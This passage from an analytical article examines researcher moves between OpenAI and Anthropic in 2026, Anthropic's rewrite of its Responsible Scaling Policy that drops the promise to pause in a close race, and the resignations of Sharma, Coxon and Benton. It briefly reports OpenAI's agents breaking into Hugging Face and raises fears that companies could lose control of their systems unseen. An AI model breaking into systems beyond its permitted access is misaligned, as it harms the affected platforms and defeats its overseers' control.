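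Public posts also leave out complaints. A person who has just joined a competitor may still own shares in the old company, have friends there or want to return one day, as Weng did. Silence about an old employer may therefore mean the person was content or was only being polite. Leike's criticism is informative partly because it went against these incentives.

### Did anything change after 27 February?

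Nobody appears to have published the monthly figures for moves between OpenAI and Anthropic needed to answer the question. Zeki's ratios for the two companies describe 2025, before the Pentagon deal. Its figures on where people went after leaving DeepMind cover the year to August 2026, about half of which came before the deal. DeepMind had reportedly imposed non-compete clauses of six to 12 months on some researchers, so a few of those who joined Anthropic in the summer may have resigned long before.

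The named moves cannot make up for the missing records. If five technical staff went from OpenAI to Anthropic in an ordinary month and the deal doubled that number for one month, the ten moves would stand out reasonably well in complete records, because random variation would produce ten or more only about once in 30 months. But if the press named one or two people in March, as it might in any month, readers would see nothing unusual. A large temporary effect could therefore have gone unnoticed.

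The available evidence suggests that the moves of 2026 continued an earlier pattern. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, and OpenAI had been losing engineers to it since at least 2023. Vallone moved before the Pentagon deal and Chan more than three months after it, and Pulse 2.0's account of Chan's reasons does not mention the Pentagon. In July, Chang (2026) noted in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic, but this would also have been true in earlier years.

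Even a clear increase in departures to Anthropic in the spring would be hard to attribute to the deal. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May, which gave people a financial reason to switch. OpenAI was also reorganising. Its former product chief, Kevin Weil, and its Sora video head, Bill Peebles, announced on 17 April that they were leaving, weeks after the company decided to discontinue Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). The deal would be the more likely cause if departures to Anthropic had jumped in March and then fallen back, while a steady climb through the summer would point more towards the valuation.

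The two moves to OpenAI in the autumn fit the Journal's description of Anthropic's advantage as "momentary", but they are too few to establish a reversal. Wu left Anthropic less than three weeks before its record IPO, after a little over two years there. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, she would have forfeited more than 40% of her first grant of Anthropic shares. OpenAI may have compensated her for them, but what it paid her is not public.

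## Do values also drive people out of Anthropic?

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar left Anthropic for its main competitor. Three researchers who left in 2026 went elsewhere and publicly warned about AI: Mrinank Sharma in February, Joe Benton in late August and Jacob Coxon in September. If values draw people to Anthropic, these departures suggest what such people do when they are disappointed or change their minds about where they should work.

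### Sharma's letter

Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. He studied why chatbots flatter their users and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. On 9 February 2026 he announced his resignation on X and posted a letter.

Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He was also proud of his work and felt he had achieved what he hoped to, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He criticised Anthropic briefly, in a passage The Decoder quoted about how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside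 what matters most". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that the safety team faced those pressures, but Sharma had written about the whole organisation.

The American Bazaar reported that he planned to take a degree in poetry and practise "courageous speech". He wanted to write in a way that placed "poetic truth alongside scientific truth", so another AI company was unlikely to recruit him.

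The Wall Street Journal wrote that Sharma left partly because Anthropic changed a safety policy. South First noted that Anthropic updated the policy's web page the day after his announcement, but that nobody had proved a connection. The more important change came later. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists no new version between May 2025 and the complete rewrite of 24 February 2026, 15 days after Sharma's announcement. He may have objected to a draft, since as head of a safeguards team he would probably have known about the rewrite. But the passages of his letter that news outlets quoted do not mention the policy, so the link is plausible but unproven.

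### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, used if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company grouped these into AI Safety Levels. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

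Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2 of the policy included an exception, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to admit the danger and press the US government to regulate.

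Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits the company only to the plans. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. The table simplifies the change.

| Situation | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
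| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| All leading competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| The race is close and a competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, with the exception described above | No commitment to delay |

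The last row matters most because the situation it describes looks much like 2026. In a close race, Anthropic no longer promises to wait before being the first to cross a threshold.

In return, the company promised to publish more. It must report on the risks of its models every three to six months and submit some of those reports to outside reviewers. It must also grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

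Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

The company also gave practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and one company may be unable to build some safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services from stealing a model.

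This reasoning seems inconsistent with Anthropic's stance in the contract dispute. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Two days later, Amodei refused to drop the red lines, although a competitor could take the contract and soon did. So Anthropic was willing to keep a limit alone when the Pentagon objected, but not when doing so meant falling behind competitors in building better models. The two positions can be reconciled, because refusing a use loses Anthropic a customer, while a long pause could end its place among the leading developers and, with it, most of its influence. Still, someone who admired the company for refusing the Pentagon might reasonably have been dismayed by version 3.0.

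The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as part of a trend of companies weakening their safety commitments as potential profits grow, though it added that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had a robust commitment either. thezvi accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, but credited it for saying so before the promises came due. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop and that the new commitments "still have some heft".

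Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so whether it broke a promise depends partly on what its staff had told people. Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted by thezvi, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old version was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise. He also argued that the policy had given employees "social license" to work there. If he is right, the promise to pause was part of what Anthropic offered recruits who worried about safety, and the company withdrew it after many of them had joined.

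### Coxon: "Neither company is acting responsibly"

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there.

In a seven-post thread on X, Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not be launched "from a private company's Slack".

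In the thread, Coxon attacks the reasoning behind version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, though he does not mention the policy. Anthropic treats the race as a fact it has to work within. Coxon replied that anyone who accepts the race needs "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thought better ones existed. American companies might agree to slow down, which he considered more likely after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A global race might require a bigger sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) introduced his interview with TIME as an account of why he believed the race was putting humanity at risk.

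Coxon sounded milder about Anthropic when he spoke to Mills. He had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought people sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify pushing ahead. His complaint was therefore mostly about the situation Anthropic had put itself in, and he doubted that any company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

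Coxon made the clearest financial sacrifice of anyone in this story. He told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left two months short. The size of his grant is not public. If it was $10 million on a four-year schedule, $1.25 million, an eighth of it, would have vested in early November. That portion would have been worth about $1.8 million at the IPO if Anthropic had priced the grant at its May valuation. He also gave up the other seven-eighths of the grant.

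However, Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two and a half years. He may already have been rich enough for the loss to matter less. But he criticised OpenAI just as publicly, so he was hardly protecting his shares there.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

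Anthropic's employees were more forthcoming, and they mostly agreed with Coxon. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to ensure that a superhuman system would obey its creators. He considered the risk from current models low. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

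Amodei agreed with Coxon even though Coxon had just accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. In July, Amodei had already joined more than 1,000 technology workers in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, so the two wanted a similar outcome. They disagreed about what a company should do until governments or competitors agree to slow down. Amodei would carry on, and Coxon no longer wanted to take part.

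The thread passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and roughly one million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Leike had made nearly the same argument, so the difference probably reflects how worried the public had become by September more than anything specific to Anthropic.

### Benton's case for outside checks

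Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left about two weeks before he explained his decision in an essay on 11 September. Coxon's resignation prompted the essay but did not cause Benton's departure, which International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) wrongly placed a few days after Coxon's. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, as was Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

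In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expressed the same fears as Coxon. He thought humanity might not survive AI agents smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but he attributed that partly to luck.

Benton differed from Coxon on what to do first. Coxon urged researchers to call for different conditions and was optimistic about coordination. Benton doubted the political will for a slowdown would appear while nobody outside the companies could see what they were building. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near-misses, and let outsiders check their safety measures.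 He thought merely holding progress at its current pace could be a win.

Benton's essay is also less of a protest. He wrote that the problem was "not about one particular company" and described many former colleagues as people who wanted to do right but felt trapped. An AI company cannot credibly inspect itself, so his new job is easier to do from outside, and he could have left even if he thought Anthropic was the best of the AI companies.

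### A proposal for drone swarms

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest earlier in the year, while it and the Pentagon were arguing over the red lines. The contest sought technology for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Some people may have admired Anthropic in March because they thought it was refusing to help build weapons, and the report complicates that view.

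The entry may be consistent with the red lines, which exclude fully autonomous weapons but not military work in general. Drones can fly in formation by themselves while a person chooses what they attack. It is unclear whether Anthropic's proposal kept a person in that role, and the company does not appear to have explained publicly how the proposal fit its red lines.

Neither Coxon nor Benton mentioned the contest. But an engineer who joined Anthropic to avoid all weapons work would have misjudged the company, and one who shared Kalinowski's enthusiasm for military drones might have been pleased.

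### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith held many of the same beliefs but joined Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design Claude's character.

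In his essay, he gave at least a 10% chance that companies like Anthropic, his new employer, would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic to try.

He joined anyway, for roughly these reasons:

1. Other companies will probably build the technology if Anthropic does not. Without that assumption, he saw no good case for building superintelligence now.
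2. A leading AI company can do useful things that outsiders cannot do as well, such as studying the most advanced models, demonstrating dangerous behaviour and setting an example for the industry. He thought Anthropic unusually likely to do them.
3. These benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.
4. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, one person's work there can still do good.

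The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which lets Carlsmith join without settling whether Anthropic is good for the world. This step is also the easiest to abuse, since almost anyone can persuade themselves that their own job is the exception. Carlsmith feared that working there would change his opinions or make him less willing to voice them, so he agreed with the company beforehand that he could write freely about most subjects. He acknowledged that owning equity could make him reluctant to push for anything that would hurt the business, but he planned to accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom.

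He also hoped that if he came to think working at Anthropic was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. He thought the company might one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would. Less than four months later, version 3.0 removed the written promise that might have forced the company to pause.

### Shared fears, different employers

Coxon and Carlsmith both chose Anthropic partly because they thought it more careful than its competitors, and both were prepared to leave. Recruiting on values predictably carries this risk. Employees who joined because of the company's principles have probably been watching for signs that it is falling short, and a change in safety policy may remove their main reason for being there. The same change gives employees who joined for the money little reason to resign.

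Leaving doesn't always mean the company has become worse, though. Hubinger, Carlsmith, Benton and Coxon all took the risk of human extinction seriously. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, Carlsmith joined it, Benton went to inspect companies like it, and Coxon decided to leave the industry. They disagreed largely about facts and predictions: whether a careful company restrains the race or speeds it up, whether employees can change what it does, and whether governments will act in time. Their jobs also differed. Coxon's work on pre-training made models more capable, so he had more reason than Carlsmith to think he was personally adding to the danger.

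Three departures from a company with several thousand employees are weak evidence of how common such exits are, and they are compatible with Amodei's claim that Anthropic keeps its staff better than anyone else in the industry. They also didn't help OpenAI compete for talent. Sharma chose poetry, Benton went to METR, and OpenAI probably had little to offer Coxon, who had already left it once.
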